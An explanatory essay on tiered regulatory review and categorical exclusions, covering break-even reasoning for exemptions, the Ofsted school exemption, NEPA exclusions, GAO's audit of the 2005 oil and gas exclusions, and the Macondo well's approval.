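# Risk Tiers and Categorical Exclusions: Who Gets Full Review and Who Is Waved Through

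## How tiered review works and how cases end up in the wrong tier

An authority that has to approve or supervise many actions, products or firms can use tiered review to ration scrutiny. It sorts cases into tiers by the harm it expects from them, and every case in a tier gets the same depth of review. The riskiest cases get full review, the deepest examination the regime offers, before they may go ahead. The most routine cases fall in the exempt tier and may go ahead without individual review, or with only a brief check. United States agencies sort their own projects this way under environmental law, and regulators sort medical devices. The makers of AI coding agents (programs that write and run software on a user's behalf) use tiers to decide which commands an agent may carry out without asking anyone.

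### The parts of a tiered regime

An inspection scheme for English schools had most of the parts of a tiered review system. From 2012 to 2020, the Department for Education exempted mainstream state schools with the top inspection grade, "outstanding", from routine inspection. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, gives its own account of the exemption in *A return to inspection* (2022). The grade served as the proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for risk, because nobody can see directly whether a school is about to decline. The scheme also had an override, a rule that sends a case back to review even though it fits an exempt category. Ofsted could still inspect an exempt school if performance data, staffing data or complaints raised concerns, or if the school changed significantly, for instance by taking on another age group.

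Other regimes use size, type of activity or intended use as the proxy. These proxies are all crude, and to some extent they have to be. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, point out that scoring low risks precisely would use up the resources that the sorting is supposed to save, so any classification at the bottom of the scale is likely to be "broad brush".

The regulator may then assign each case to a tier itself, hire a contractor to do it, or leave it to the party that wants to act, which is called self-classification. Black and Baldwin (2010) report in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* that environmental firms in England and Ireland often did their own numerical risk scoring, while the Portuguese regulator could contract the work out. Firms have an interest in being placed in a light tier, while regulators can have reasons to favor either lighter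 or heavier ones. Black and Baldwin describe divisions within an agency that "bid up" their risks to attract staff, agencies that tend to label only as many risks "high" as they have the means to handle, and fee scales that reward an agency for keeping firms in the expensive tiers.

Some regimes let the regulator grant exemptions one at a time. *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation* (Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues) shows in a theoretical model that this can raise welfare, and perhaps even reduce pollution, by shifting the clean-up to polluters who can do it cheaply. The result depends on the regulator being unconstrained, fully informed and benevolent.

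Some exemptions require the operator to notify the regulator or register, while others let it go ahead without leaving a record. If there is no register, the regulator does not know how many exempt cases there are or where to find them. Anyone who later audits exempt cases to see whether they belonged in the tier needs a list of them, and must build one if it doesn't exist.

### When to exempt a category

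Authorities sort cases into tiers because they cannot review everything. Black and Baldwin cite a 2007 figure that Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety, inspected the average firm once every 14.5 years. About 60% of its inspection effort went to investigating accidents. Review also delays applicants, most of whom are harmless, since high risks tend to be concentrated in a small proportion of firms. The alternative, as an interviewee explained in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, is to treat every firm the same, for example by visiting all premises once a year instead of some every six months and others every two years. Opponents of tiering object that it treats some firms too lightly and leaves too much to the regulator's discretion. Black and Baldwin's partial answer is that overloaded regulators have always chosen which rules to enforce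 and where, and an explicit risk framework at least makes those choices visible.

The basic rule for making that choice is short. Review a category when

p × d × L > c

where p is the share of cases in the category that are harmful, d is the share of those harmful cases that a review would catch, L is the loss from one harmful case, and c is the cost of one review, including the cost of delay. The left side is the loss that an average review prevents. Dividing c by d × L gives the break-even p, the share of harmful cases at which review just pays for itself.

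In a hypothetical example, a harmful project does $10 million of damage, a review catches 80% of harmful projects, and each review costs $50,000. The break-even p is then 50,000 ÷ (0.8 × 10,000,000), or 0.625%. If only 0.1% of projects in some category are harmful, the average review there prevents $8,000 of damage at a cost of $50,000, so the agency should exempt the category. Preventing one $10 million loss would take 1,250 reviews on average and cost $62.5 million.

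Now suppose that sponsors of harmful projects learn of the exemption and reshape their projects to fit it, until p reaches 0.7%. The average review would then prevent $56,000 of damage, and the exemption would no longer pay. In a category of 1,000 projects with one harmful project, it takes only six more harmful ones to reach 0.7%. An exemption that an agency based on good evidence can therefore be wrong a few years later, because the exemption itself changed what people put into the category.

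The break-even probability depends on whose costs c includes. If the agency counts only its own staff time, say $10,000 of the $50,000, it will put the break-even at 0.125% and review far too many projects. An applicant who pays for the delay and bears none of the damage would never choose review, which is the argument against letting applicants classify their own projects. The quality of the review matters just as much. A hurried reviewer who catches only 10% of harmful projects raises the break-even p to 5%, so some categories may be worth reviewing only if the review is careful.

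Large losses cause a different problem. If one harmful case could do $10 billion of damage, the break-even p falls to one in 160,000, and no agency can estimate a rate that low from its records. Even if the true rate were eight times the break-even, 10,000 cases would more often than not include no disaster. A clean history is therefore weak evidence for an exemption when the worst outcome is very bad. Black and Baldwin argue more generally that regulators cannot easily derive reliable probabilities from infrequent events, although the language of risk scores tends to hide this.

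Doctors face nearly the same choice when deciding whether to order a test. In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer described a "test threshold". *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, defines it as the probability below which a disease is too unlikely to warrant testing or treatment. The equation for this threshold in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* has four terms, because a test may be right or wrong about a sick patient and right or wrong about a healthy one. The review rule above has no term for wrongly refusing a harmless project, which is the equivalent of treating a healthy patient by mistake. Where such refusals are common, c should include the losses they cause. Economists have studied a similar problem with emission taxes. In *Optimal coverage of an emission tax*, De Cara, Henry and Jayet look for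 the size below which a polluter should be exempt by weighing the gains from a broader tax against the costs of monitoring, reporting and verification.

Under the rule, a regulator should focus scrutiny where it prevents the most harm for its cost, which is not always where the risk is highest. Black and Baldwin illustrate this with two invented companies. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk, but it is disorganised and spread over many sites, so £5,000 of enforcement reduces its risk only to 70. Millco presents 80 units, and the same £5,000 reduces its risk to 20. A regulator with £5,000 to spend therefore removes three times as much risk at Millco, even though Scatterco is the riskier company.

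### Two kinds of error

A false exemption is a dangerous case in the exempt tier. A needless review is a harmless case that has to wait for review. With a given proxy, an authority can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other, because dangerous and harmless cases overlap on whatever feature the proxy measures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency sorts 1,000 building projects by area:

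| Area of project | Projects | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 hectares | 600 | 2 | 0.33% |
| 5 to 10 hectares | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Over 10 hectares | 150 | 13 | 8.7% |

If the agency exempts all projects under 5 hectares, it exempts two harmful projects and reviews 382 harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 10 hectares cuts the needless reviews to 137 but increases the number of harmful projects exempted to seven. At a break-even harm rate of 0.625%, the 5-hectare threshold is better, because projects between 5 and 10 hectares are harmful often enough to justify review and smaller ones are not.

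Even with the cutoff in the right place, two harmful projects still get through. A disaster in an exempt tier therefore does not by itself show that the exemption was a mistake. To judge that, one also needs to know how many cases went through safely and how much effort it would have taken to review them all. The agency could reduce both kinds of error by finding a better proxy, perhaps one that combined area with distance from a river, or by adding an override for small projects on fragile ground. Either change would make each case take more effort to sort.

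How far to favor one error over the other depends on how much harm each does. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because the untreated disease can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious patch in the lung. Regulators are also under pressure to avoid the more visible error, largely regardless of how much harm each does. When a false exemption ends in harm, the victim and the date can be identified, and Black and Baldwin note how hard it is to explain to the media afterwards that firms of that class were not a priority. Needless review burdens many applicants a little each, and few of them can prove that they were harmless all along.

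### Five ways into the wrong tier

Some false exemptions are just the price of a sensible line. The rest arise in ways that an authority could, at least in principle, do something about:

1. The category is too broad or out of date, and takes in dangerous cases that its drafters did not have in mind.
2. An interested party classifies its own case and chooses the lighter tier.
3. The applicant splits an action into smaller pieces, or shapes it, so that it fits the exemption.
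4. The thing changes after its classification, and nobody sorts it again.
5. Somebody reaches the same effect by a different route that happens to be exempt.

Economists have gathered a fair amount of evidence that firms adjust their size or products to qualify for lighter regulation. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) collects several studies of rules that spare small businesses. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman showed that some American firms stayed small to avoid stricter reporting under securities law, and Holder, Karim and Robin found that the reports of such firms were poorer than those of firms only moderately above the threshold. Becker and Henderson presented evidence that production moved to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that the shift contributed to worse air quality. Kaplow also cites simulations by Whitefoot and Skerlos of fuel-economy standards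 that were lighter for larger vehicles. The likely response was a shift to larger vehicles, with worse mileage and more carbon dioxide. Most of these are exemptions from standing rules rather than from review before an action, but they create the same incentive.

In Kaplow's model, such a move can raise or lower welfare, because a firm that shrinks to qualify for an exemption does more damage per unit of output than it did under regulation but also produces fewer units. For the same reason, a higher cost of compliance does not necessarily justify a more generous exemption. The size of the problem is also uncertain. *Threshold-based-exemption in environmental regulation and firms dynamics*, a job-market paper, reports that 40% of firms benefit from an exemption for low emissions and that firms cluster around the threshold. Yet in its model of California's carbon market, abolishing the exemption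 raises output by only 0.05%.

The English schools show how much can change after something is classified. When the exemption ended, 43% of the 3,400 exempt schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection. Many will have had a new head teacher and new governors in that time. In the school year 2021/22, Ofsted carried out graded inspections of about 370 of the exempt schools, on average more than 13 years after their last one. Only 17% kept the top grade. Another 62% dropped to "good", which is little cause for concern, but 21% fell to "requires improvement" or "inadequate", the two lowest grades. The override had not caught these schools because Ofsted had assessed their data many times without finding enough concern to prompt an inspection.

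The 17% figure probably overstates the decline. Ofsted first inspected the schools that had waited longest, and it had rewritten its inspection framework in the meantime, so part of the fall may reflect the new framework. Some of the decline may also have happened years earlier under other leadership. Whittaker, in *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*, reported that 40% of the outstanding schools inspected in a later year kept the grade. Judged by the share receiving one of the two lowest grades, the formerly exempt schools did clearly worse than others only at primary level, where the figure was 21%, compared with 10% of all primaries. Among secondary schools, the figures were 21% and 20%. Even with these caveats, a top grade from a decade earlier was a poor guide to whether a school needed a visit.

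### Neglected tiers and small risks that add up

Risk-based regulation directs a regulator's effort towards the largest threats to its objectives. Research on it, like the regulators themselves, has mostly focused on high risks. Black and Baldwin's 2012 article is about low risks and studies the four environmental regulators of the United Kingdom and Ireland. It starts from the premise that "low risk" in practice means "low priority". The label describes where the agency will spend its time, and two agencies may disagree about whether, for example, diffuse pollution from farms deserves attention.

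Black and Baldwin classify low risks by whether they are inherent or "net", and by whether they are stable or may change and accumulate. An inherently low-risk activity could not do intolerable harm even if the operator managed it badly. A net low-risk activity could do serious harm, but good management or safety equipment keeps the risk in check. Inherently low and stable risks are sound candidates for exemption. A net low risk that may change is harder to exempt safely, because its low rating depends on managers who may leave or grow complacent, and on inspections that the regulator has perhaps cut back because the risk was low. Assessors also tend to overrate management. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators who reviewed old assessments found their staff had overrated the quality of firms' controls by about 30%.

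Risks that accumulate across many sites are harder to see. One farm that washes down its milking parlour puts a little effluent into a river, and no sensible regulator would spend much on it. When thousands of farms on the same river do so, the total may be more than the river can absorb. Whether a regulator notices depends on what Black and Baldwin call "bundling", or how it groups risks when scoring them. An agency that scores each site separately will find thousands of trivial risks, while one that scores the practice of washing down parlours will find one very large risk. Black and Baldwin draw a parallel with finance, where positions that look tolerable in each firm may together threaten the whole system. Their earlier article counts the failure to respond to this combined risk among the causes of the financial crisis of 2007–9.

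The review rule goes wrong here because it assesses each case separately. Suppose that each of 3,000 farms does $2,000 of damage a year. A $50,000 review of any one farm would make no sense, yet together they do $6 million of damage a year. A general rule about effluent that cost $1 million a year to run and halved the damage would be well worth having. Scotland used binding rules of this kind for water pollution. They apply to everyone who carries out the activity, and nobody has to wait for a permit.

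Some evidence supports the regulators who cut back on inspections. Black and Baldwin cite findings that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between visits make little or no difference to how fast compliance decays. If that holds widely, then d is small for routine inspection and exemption does less harm than it appears to. They still think neglect is dangerous, mainly because a regulator who has stopped looking may not learn that a risk has grown. Many field officers in their survey said that changes in risk are very hard to spot and often come to light through complaints, after somebody has suffered a nuisance or worse.

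The usual remedy is a small number of random checks. The Hampton Review, a 2005 British government review of regulation, endorsed tiering and argued that it should always include some random inspection to test whether the risk assessments were right. Black and Baldwin support random inspection as a way to counter "model myopia", the habit of looking only for dangers the risk model already lists. Their support depends on inspectors being free to depart from the model's checklist.

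Random checks detect common faults much more easily than rare ones. Visits to a few dozen long-exempt schools would have shown that a fifth of such schools had declined badly. Telling a category with 0.1% harmful projects from one with 0.7% takes far more checks. If each review has an 80% chance of catching a harmful project, 500 reviews would find an average of 0.4 at the lower rate and 2.8 at the higher. At $50,000 each, those reviews would cost $25 million, although an audit after the fact delays nobody and should cost less per case.

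## Categorical exclusions in United States environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of a project before they carry it out, fund it or permit it. An agency may still approve a damaging project after review, because the law prescribes only a procedure. NEPA also covers many private projects, such as pipelines across federal land, because they need federal permits. The Forest Service alone completed 14,574 reviews in fiscal years 2008 to 2012, most of them short.

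### Three levels of review

Categorical exclusions are the exempt tier of environmental review. Each one covers a type of action, such as repainting a building, that an agency has found normally has no significant effect on the environment. An action of that type can go ahead after a brief check.

If no exclusion fits and the agency expects no significant effects or is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment. The agency then either issues a "finding of no significant impact", which lets the project proceed, or determines that the project needs an environmental impact statement, which is NEPA's full review. For an impact statement, the agency must compare the project with alternatives, publish a draft, take comments from the public and other agencies, and answer them in the final version.

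The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, collected the available figures on time and cost in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014). *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), an analysis for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, reports the legal limits in the table, which date from 2023.

| | Categorical exclusion | Environmental assessment | Environmental impact statement |
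|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit since 2023 | – | 1 year, 75 pages | 2 years, with extra time for very complex cases; at most 300 pages |
| Average time before the limits | 1–2 days (Department of Energy); 177 days (Forest Service) | 13 months (Department of Energy); about 18 months (Forest Service) | 4.6 years (all agencies, 2012) |
| Median payment to contractors, Department of Energy, 2003–2012 | no data | $65,000 | $1.4 million |

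These figures are rough. Most agencies do not track what reviews cost, and the Department of Energy counts only what it pays contractors, not its own staff's time. Its figure of one or two days for an exclusion is an estimate by officials. The Forest Service's 177 days include consultations required by other laws, which may explain much of the gap between the two agencies. The 2023 limits have had a modest effect on length. Zapatka and Landau found that 83% of later assessments for energy projects stayed within 75 pages, but 35% of impact statements still exceeded 300 pages.

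### How many decisions use each level

The usual estimate, from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, is that about 95% of reviews are categorical exclusions, less than 5% are environmental assessments and less than 1% are environmental impact statements. CEQ relied on information from agencies, many of which did not routinely count their exclusions or assessments. GAO found that exclusions made up 95% of reviews at the Department of Energy and 78% at the Forest Service, though both agencies said their systems left out some routine exclusions. The Federal Highway Administration estimated its own share at about 96%. CEQ's estimate is therefore plausible as an order of magnitude, but the true share varies with the work an agency does.

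A better count is now available for energy. Zapatka and Landau used documents from about 60,000 reviews, which a government laboratory had collected and put into a standard format. Of the 31,508 reviews that concerned energy, 91% were exclusions. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the Interior Department agency that runs most of the oil and gas leasing on federal land. But those two agencies led nearly 98% of the reviews in the count, so it is weak evidence about other agencies. Data remain sparse for the Army Corps of Engineers, the Forest Service and the bureau in charge of offshore energy.

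Such percentages count a new roof and a new power line as one decision each. The few projects that need an impact statement tend to be large and expensive, and Zapatka and Landau found that solar projects with more generating capacity were more likely to get a deeper review. That pattern is desirable if size is a fair proxy for environmental damage, but it doesn't show whether the small projects were harmless.

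### How an agency creates an exclusion

An agency has to show that a whole category of actions normally does no significant harm. The current procedure is in a memorandum of 9 April 2026 by the Council's chairman, Scarlett (2026), in *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*. It has three steps:

1. The agency compiles a written record of its evidence.
2. It consults the Council, typically for 30 days.
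3. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and says where the public can find the record.

The evidence for a categorical exclusion often consists of past reviews. If an agency has assessed many short access roads and found no significant impact each time, it may reasonably conclude that the next one needs no assessment. If those findings depended on a precaution, such as not building during a certain season, the exclusion should require it too. Agencies can also rely on expert judgment, published research or another agency's exclusion for similar work. The exclusion should state its limits plainly, for instance "less than one mile in length".

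Past assessments are limited as evidence because they record what officials predicted. Scarlett suggests that agencies also consider what happened after earlier projects where they have such data, but adds that no one is required to collect it. An agency that had been too optimistic about the effects of its access roads for twenty years could use those predictions to justify an exclusion without inspecting any of the roads.

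The standard of proof is also lower than it sounds. Scarlett reads "normally" as "considerably more often than not". A category in which 10 of every 100 actions would do significant harm would arguably still qualify, yet 10% is far above any of the break-even rates in the earlier $10 million example. Even if the override caught nine of the ten harmful actions, one would remain among the 91 that went ahead, a rate of 1.1% against a break-even of 0.625%. Real categories are probably much safer, but the example shows how much depends on the override.

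### How an official applies one

The override in NEPA is the check for "extraordinary circumstances", meaning features of a particular project or site that could make a normally harmless action harmful. For example, BLM has an exclusion for snow fences built for safety, but it would still make this check if a county wanted to put one up on BLM land to keep drifts off a road.

The official first checks whether the text of the exclusion covers the fence, which it does for a plain fence. If the county also wants to lay a gravel track to reach the fence, the official must either find a second exclusion that covers the track or write an environmental assessment.

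The official then checks the project against the list of extraordinary circumstances. At the time of a 2009 GAO audit, BLM's list had 12 items, including significant effects on endangered species, historic or cultural sites, and human health and safety. It also included cumulative effects, meaning a project's effects in combination with other projects. Suppose the bureau's archaeologist reports that the fence would cut through the remains of an old wagon trail and might do serious damage. The county can move the fence, and if the new line avoids the damage, the exclusion applies again. If the county insists on the old line, the official prepares an assessment, which leads to either a finding of no significant impact or an impact statement.

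According to Scarlett, an official may also conclude that significant damage is unlikely and use the exclusion anyway, provided that the agency's procedures permit this and the official briefly records why. But the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) still treat a listed circumstance as ruling out an exclusion. The department has, however, removed the items on highly controversial effects, on possible violations of environmental law, and on harm to poor and minority communities from its list. Its reasons were that officials misread the first, that the second belongs to the decision on the project itself, and that the President had revoked the order behind the third.

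Last, the official may have to document the decision, and the amount of documentation depends on the exclusion. Interior requires no record for using ten of its department-wide exclusions, which was also the rule before 2025, but it does require one for clearing flammable vegetation with controlled burns and for restoring land after a fire. The fence must still comply with the Endangered Species Act and the National Historic Preservation Act, because an exclusion shortens only the review under NEPA.

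### Exclusions that Congress writes

Congress itself sometimes decides which actions to exclude. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) distinguishes two ways it does so.

Congress can direct an agency to create an exclusion. The agency must still show that the category normally does no significant harm, and it can add limits. After a 2012 law, for example, highway and transit officials wrote an exclusion for rebuilding roads damaged in a declared disaster, provided that the new road largely matched the old one and work began within two years. This process takes about two years on average and can fail. Officials proposed exclusions for another group of transport projects in 2000 but withdrew them in 2002 because public comments varied too widely.

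Congress can also write an exclusion into a statute, as it did in 2014 for some renewals of grazing permits. Such an exclusion takes effect at once, without the usual finding that the actions are harmless. Congress may simply want them done faster. The agency cannot narrow the exclusion if it proves harmful, and the check for extraordinary circumstances, which can override an exclusion, may not apply unless the statute provides for it. In 2010, the Council encouraged agencies to make the check whenever a statute was silent, but it rescinded that guidance in 2026.

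### The audit of the oil and gas exclusions

Congress did this for oil and gas in section 390 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. None of BLM's existing exclusions covered permits to drill. Section 390 created five for work on federal oil and gas leases:

- disturbing less than 5 acres of ground at a time, if the total on the lease stays within 150 acres and the agency has already analyzed the site;
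- drilling where somebody has drilled within the past five years;
- drilling in a developed field, if a plan or review from the past five years treated such drilling as foreseeable;
- laying a pipeline in a corridor approved within the past five years;
- maintaining a minor activity, but not constructing or substantially renovating a building.

Most of these exclusions use a recent disturbance or study as a proxy. If the ground already has a well on it, or an official studied the field three years ago, another review would presumably reveal little. This is sensible as long as the earlier study was good and the new work resembles the work it covered. BLM took the view that it did not have to check for extraordinary circumstances, although its staff still inspected drilling sites and could impose conditions.

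GAO's *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009) examined the first three years, for which it gathered data from all the field offices involved and drew a random sample of 215 decision documents. BLM had used the exclusions for about 6,100 of 22,000 drilling permits, or 28%, and for some 800 other approvals. Three offices, in Wyoming, New Mexico and Utah, accounted for almost two-thirds of the permits. The auditors found six kinds of violation of the law:

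| Violation | Cases found | Field offices |
|---|---|---|
| One document approved several wells | 30 | 11 |
| A drilling exclusion covered something other than an oil or gas well | 7 in the sample, over 140 in office records | 11 |
| Work took place after the five-year limit | 3 | 3 |
| Nobody had drilled at the supposedly drilled site | 5 | 2 |
| The maintenance exclusion covered ineligible work | 4 | 2 |
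| No earlier environmental document supported the approval | 1 | 1 |

GAO's sample was too small to show how common each violation was, and some violations were much more serious than others. A Colorado office approved eight wells on one site with a single document. If each well met the conditions, the office could lawfully have signed eight separate documents. The five wells at undrilled sites are more troubling, because earlier drilling was the only reason to presume that a new well there would add little harm. In 2007, eight years after the time limit had passed, a Wyoming office approved a pipeline in a corridor that dated from 1994. GAO called many of the violations technical but thought others might have left BLM and the public uninformed about environmental consequences.

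Compliance with BLM's own guidance was worse. Staff departed from it in 85% of the sampled offices, most often by failing to justify properly why an exclusion applied. The auditors blamed unclear instructions and weak oversight. The statute was also vague; for instance, it did not define "individual surface disturbances", and offices interpreted the phrase differently.

GAO advised Congress to consider clarifying section 390 and recommended that BLM issue clearer guidance, standardize its documents and supervise its offices more closely. Interior accepted the recommendations and promised immediate action. According to the Department of the Interior's *Impact of Energy Policy Act of 2005*, BLM had already clarified in 2008, the year before, that its staff could choose whether to use the exclusions. Its new handbook still told them to skip the check for extraordinary circumstances.

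### New rules since 2023

For most of NEPA's history, categorical exclusions existed only in the Council's regulations and in agency procedures. In the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, Congress put them into the statute and allowed any agency to adopt an exclusion from another agency's list. The adopting agency has to consult the agency that wrote the exclusion, tell the public which one it plans to use, and document the adoption, but it does not have to compile its own evidence. The Council keeps a searchable list of more than 2,000 exclusions from over 80 agencies.

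Agencies have continued to adopt each other's exclusions in 2026. On 16 June, the Department of Energy added two from the Department of Agriculture to its own list, as announced in *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (June 16, 2026)* (2026).

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that required the Council to issue binding rules and agencies to follow them. The Council's repeal of its regulations took effect on 11 April 2025 and became final on 8 January 2026, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act Guidance* (2026). Agencies now work from the statute, their own procedures and nonbinding guidance. Interior has moved most of its procedures from regulations into a handbook, partly so that it can change them faster.

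Scarlett's memorandum of April 2026 fills part of the gap, and several of its provisions make exclusions easier to create or use. The old rules and the 2010 guidance required agencies to invite public comment on a proposed exclusion. Agencies may now skip this step unless another law requires it, and Scarlett warns them against requiring comment on adoptions. *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that the Administrative Procedure Act may still require comment. If it does, a project relying on an exclusion created without comment could face a lawsuit.

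Under the same memorandum, officials may combine several exclusions for one action, and may have a project modified to avoid an extraordinary circumstance, as with the snow fence. One agency can also rely on another's decision that an exclusion covers a shared project. If the agency that wrote an exclusion later narrows or repeals it, an agency that adopted it may keep using the old version as long as its rationale remains valid. The adopting agency may have good reasons to do so, since its projects may differ. But if the first agency acted because it had discovered harm, the adopting agency could be using an outdated exclusion, which is one way dangerous cases enter the exempt tier.

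The most important recent court ruling is *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2025. The Court told judges to defer to agencies on how far an impact statement should go into indirect effects and the effects of other projects. The case concerned full review, but Interior and the Council have both drawn on it in revising their procedures. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2020 appeals court decision, *Wild Watershed v. Hurlocker*, as an example of when the check for extraordinary circumstances may not apply to a statutory exclusion.

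### How much time exclusions save

The government wants agencies to use exclusions as much as possible. In *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026), Scarlett told Lee that she was urging a "CE first" approach, in which officials look for an exclusion, consider creating one if none exists, and check whether they can borrow one from another agency. Lee reports that an exclusion can cut permitting from several years to a few weeks in the most extreme cases.

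The usual saving is smaller than the comparison with an impact statement suggests, because most actions that could plausibly qualify for an exclusion would otherwise have had an assessment. At the Forest Service, the saving would have been 388 days, based on 2012 averages. At the Department of Energy, an exclusion replaces about a year's work with a day or two, if the officials' estimate is right. Even these figures may overstate the saving, because the actions that agencies assessed were presumably harder cases than those they excluded.

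The oil and gas exclusions saved much less per permit. Many BLM officials told GAO that a typical use saved only a few hours of staff time, because the reviews it replaced were already short. Specialists did the same analysis but wrote less of it down. Those hours added up in busy offices, probably allowing officials to process more permits. Some approvals would otherwise have needed a longer assessment, and the industry valued the greater predictability.

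Supporters of exclusions also argue that they free staff to examine riskier projects more closely. GAO's evidence for this is weak. BLM's environmental inspections did increase after 2005, but the bureau had also hired about 200 people, and GAO could not connect the increase to the exclusions. Officials said many offices had used the time saved to work through their backlog of drilling applications.

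The case for wider use of categorical exclusions is stronger if excluded actions rarely do harm. Few harms have come to light, but agencies rarely publish follow-up studies of the actions they excluded. The Council counted only 94 NEPA lawsuits in 2011, when the Department of Energy and the Forest Service alone were completing about 4,700 reviews a year combined, and the government wins most such cases. However, people can sue only over decisions they know about. GAO's audit of section 390 checked whether officials had obeyed the law but did not examine what had happened to the land.

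*NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory CEs* (Capone and Ruple, 2017) compared land disturbance from oil and gas projects approved under section 390 with disturbance from projects that had gone through an assessment or an impact statement. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the section 390 projects disturbed more ground per well. This is some evidence that review makes operators build more compactly, but it could also reflect differences between the oil and gas fields. Disturbed ground is also only one kind of damage.

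### Splitting, cumulative effects and thin records

Critics of wider use worry that sponsors will divide a large project into pieces that each fit an exclusion. Greenberg Traurig notes that the Council used to discourage agencies from combining exclusions for this reason. But officials must now make a single determination for the whole project and consider whether its combined effects are likely to cause significant harm. If they do this conscientiously, combining exclusions openly is better than approving the pieces separately. However, the evidence behind each exclusion normally concerns one kind of action on its own. Evidence that short roads and small buildings are each harmless, for example, does not show that a road leading to forty small buildings is harmless.

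Section 390 offers a real example of the piecemeal approval illustrated by the farms and their milking parlors in the previous section. A BLM official in Pinedale, Wyoming, told GAO that adding wells to one field would have required further analysis of cumulative effects under ordinary review, because the sites were so close together. With the exclusions, the office could approve the wells and their roads one at a time without that analysis. Only one of the five exclusions, the one for small disturbances, limited the total area disturbed. Its limit of 150 acres per lease still allows 30 disturbances of nearly 5 acres each.

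Other BLM officials thought that little had been lost, saying that cumulative analysis in an ordinary assessment was fairly minor. BLM also estimates the number of wells and the likely disturbance when it writes a regional land use plan, and an impact statement accompanies each plan. That statement can address cumulative effects better than a review of one well can, provided that drilling stays within the estimates. Some of the people GAO interviewed feared that the exclusions allowed BLM to exceed those estimates.

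Until the Council repealed its regulations, it required agencies to show that an excluded category had no significant effect "individually or in the aggregate". The definition that Congress enacted in 2023 does not mention aggregate effects. Agencies can still consider them, and some lists of extraordinary circumstances may cover them, but agencies now have more room to ignore them when creating an exclusion.

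One remedy is a programmatic review, which covers a whole program or region. The agency can then write shorter reviews for individual sites. Zapatka and Landau found that programmatic reviews and the later reviews that build on them made up only 161 of 1,326 assessments and impact statements for low-carbon energy (about 12%). The later reviews were faster, but that comparison excludes the time spent on the initial study. The initial study is probably worthwhile for a field that will eventually hold hundreds of wells.

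Incomplete records make all these disputes hard to settle. In GAO's audit, documents from 17 field offices contained too little information to show whether approvals complied with the law or the guidance. BLM's headquarters had also missed about 1,150 of the nearly 6,900 uses of the exclusions, largely because offices had counted several wells as one. BLM did not have to tell the public when it approved a well under section 390. Under the 2026 guidance, an agency also does not have to notify the public each time it applies an adopted exclusion.

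Short records are defensible because writing a justification for every repainted building would take more work than the harm it prevented could warrant. Scarlett asks agencies to match the evidence for an exclusion to the likely effects of the actions it covers. But adding a line to a public database takes far less work than an assessment, and Zapatka and Landau recommend that all agencies publish their decisions to apply exclusions. They also support the ePermit Act, a bill they think would improve the data.

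## The Macondo oil well, approved under an exclusion

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 crew members. The rig sank in nearly 5,000 feet of water, and the exploratory well beneath it, called Macondo, leaked for about 12 weeks until engineers capped it in mid-July. *The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander, 2011) reports that 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. Responders captured 800,000 of them, and the other 4.1 million entered the Gulf, which made this the worst oil spill in American history. By early 2018 BP had estimated its costs at about $65 billion.

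A year before the explosion, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the Interior Department's offshore regulator, had approved BP's exploration plan for the well under a categorical exclusion.

### Four reviews

Federal law divides offshore oil development into stages. Interior draws up a five-year leasing program, sells leases, approves exploration plans and, if a company finds oil, approves a plan for producing it. MMS considered environmental effects four times before drilling began at Macondo, and each later review relied on the earlier ones.

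| Review | What it covered | Size of spill assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement, April 2007 | The 2007–2012 leasing program for the Gulf, Alaska and the Atlantic | 1,500 barrels from a platform, 4,600 from a pipeline |
| Impact statement, April 2007 | 11 lease sales in the western and central Gulf | 4,600 barrels |
| Environmental assessment, October 2007 | Lease Sale 206, which included the Macondo block | More than 1,000 barrels, with no new analysis |
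| Categorical exclusion, spring 2009 | BP's exploration plan | None |

MMS based its spill sizes on past spills in United States waters. It concluded that oil from a deepwater spill would mostly break down before reaching shore and would do minimal harm to wildlife. In the statement on the lease sales, it also estimated a more than 99% chance of at least one spill above 10,000 barrels over 40 years, but Alexander found no analysis there of what such a spill would do.

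MMS knew of a much larger earlier spill. In 1979 Ixtoc I, a well in Mexican waters, blew out and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels of oil a day for nine months. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010), MMS discussed Ixtoc's effects on wildlife but left the spill out of its probability estimates because it had happened outside United States waters.

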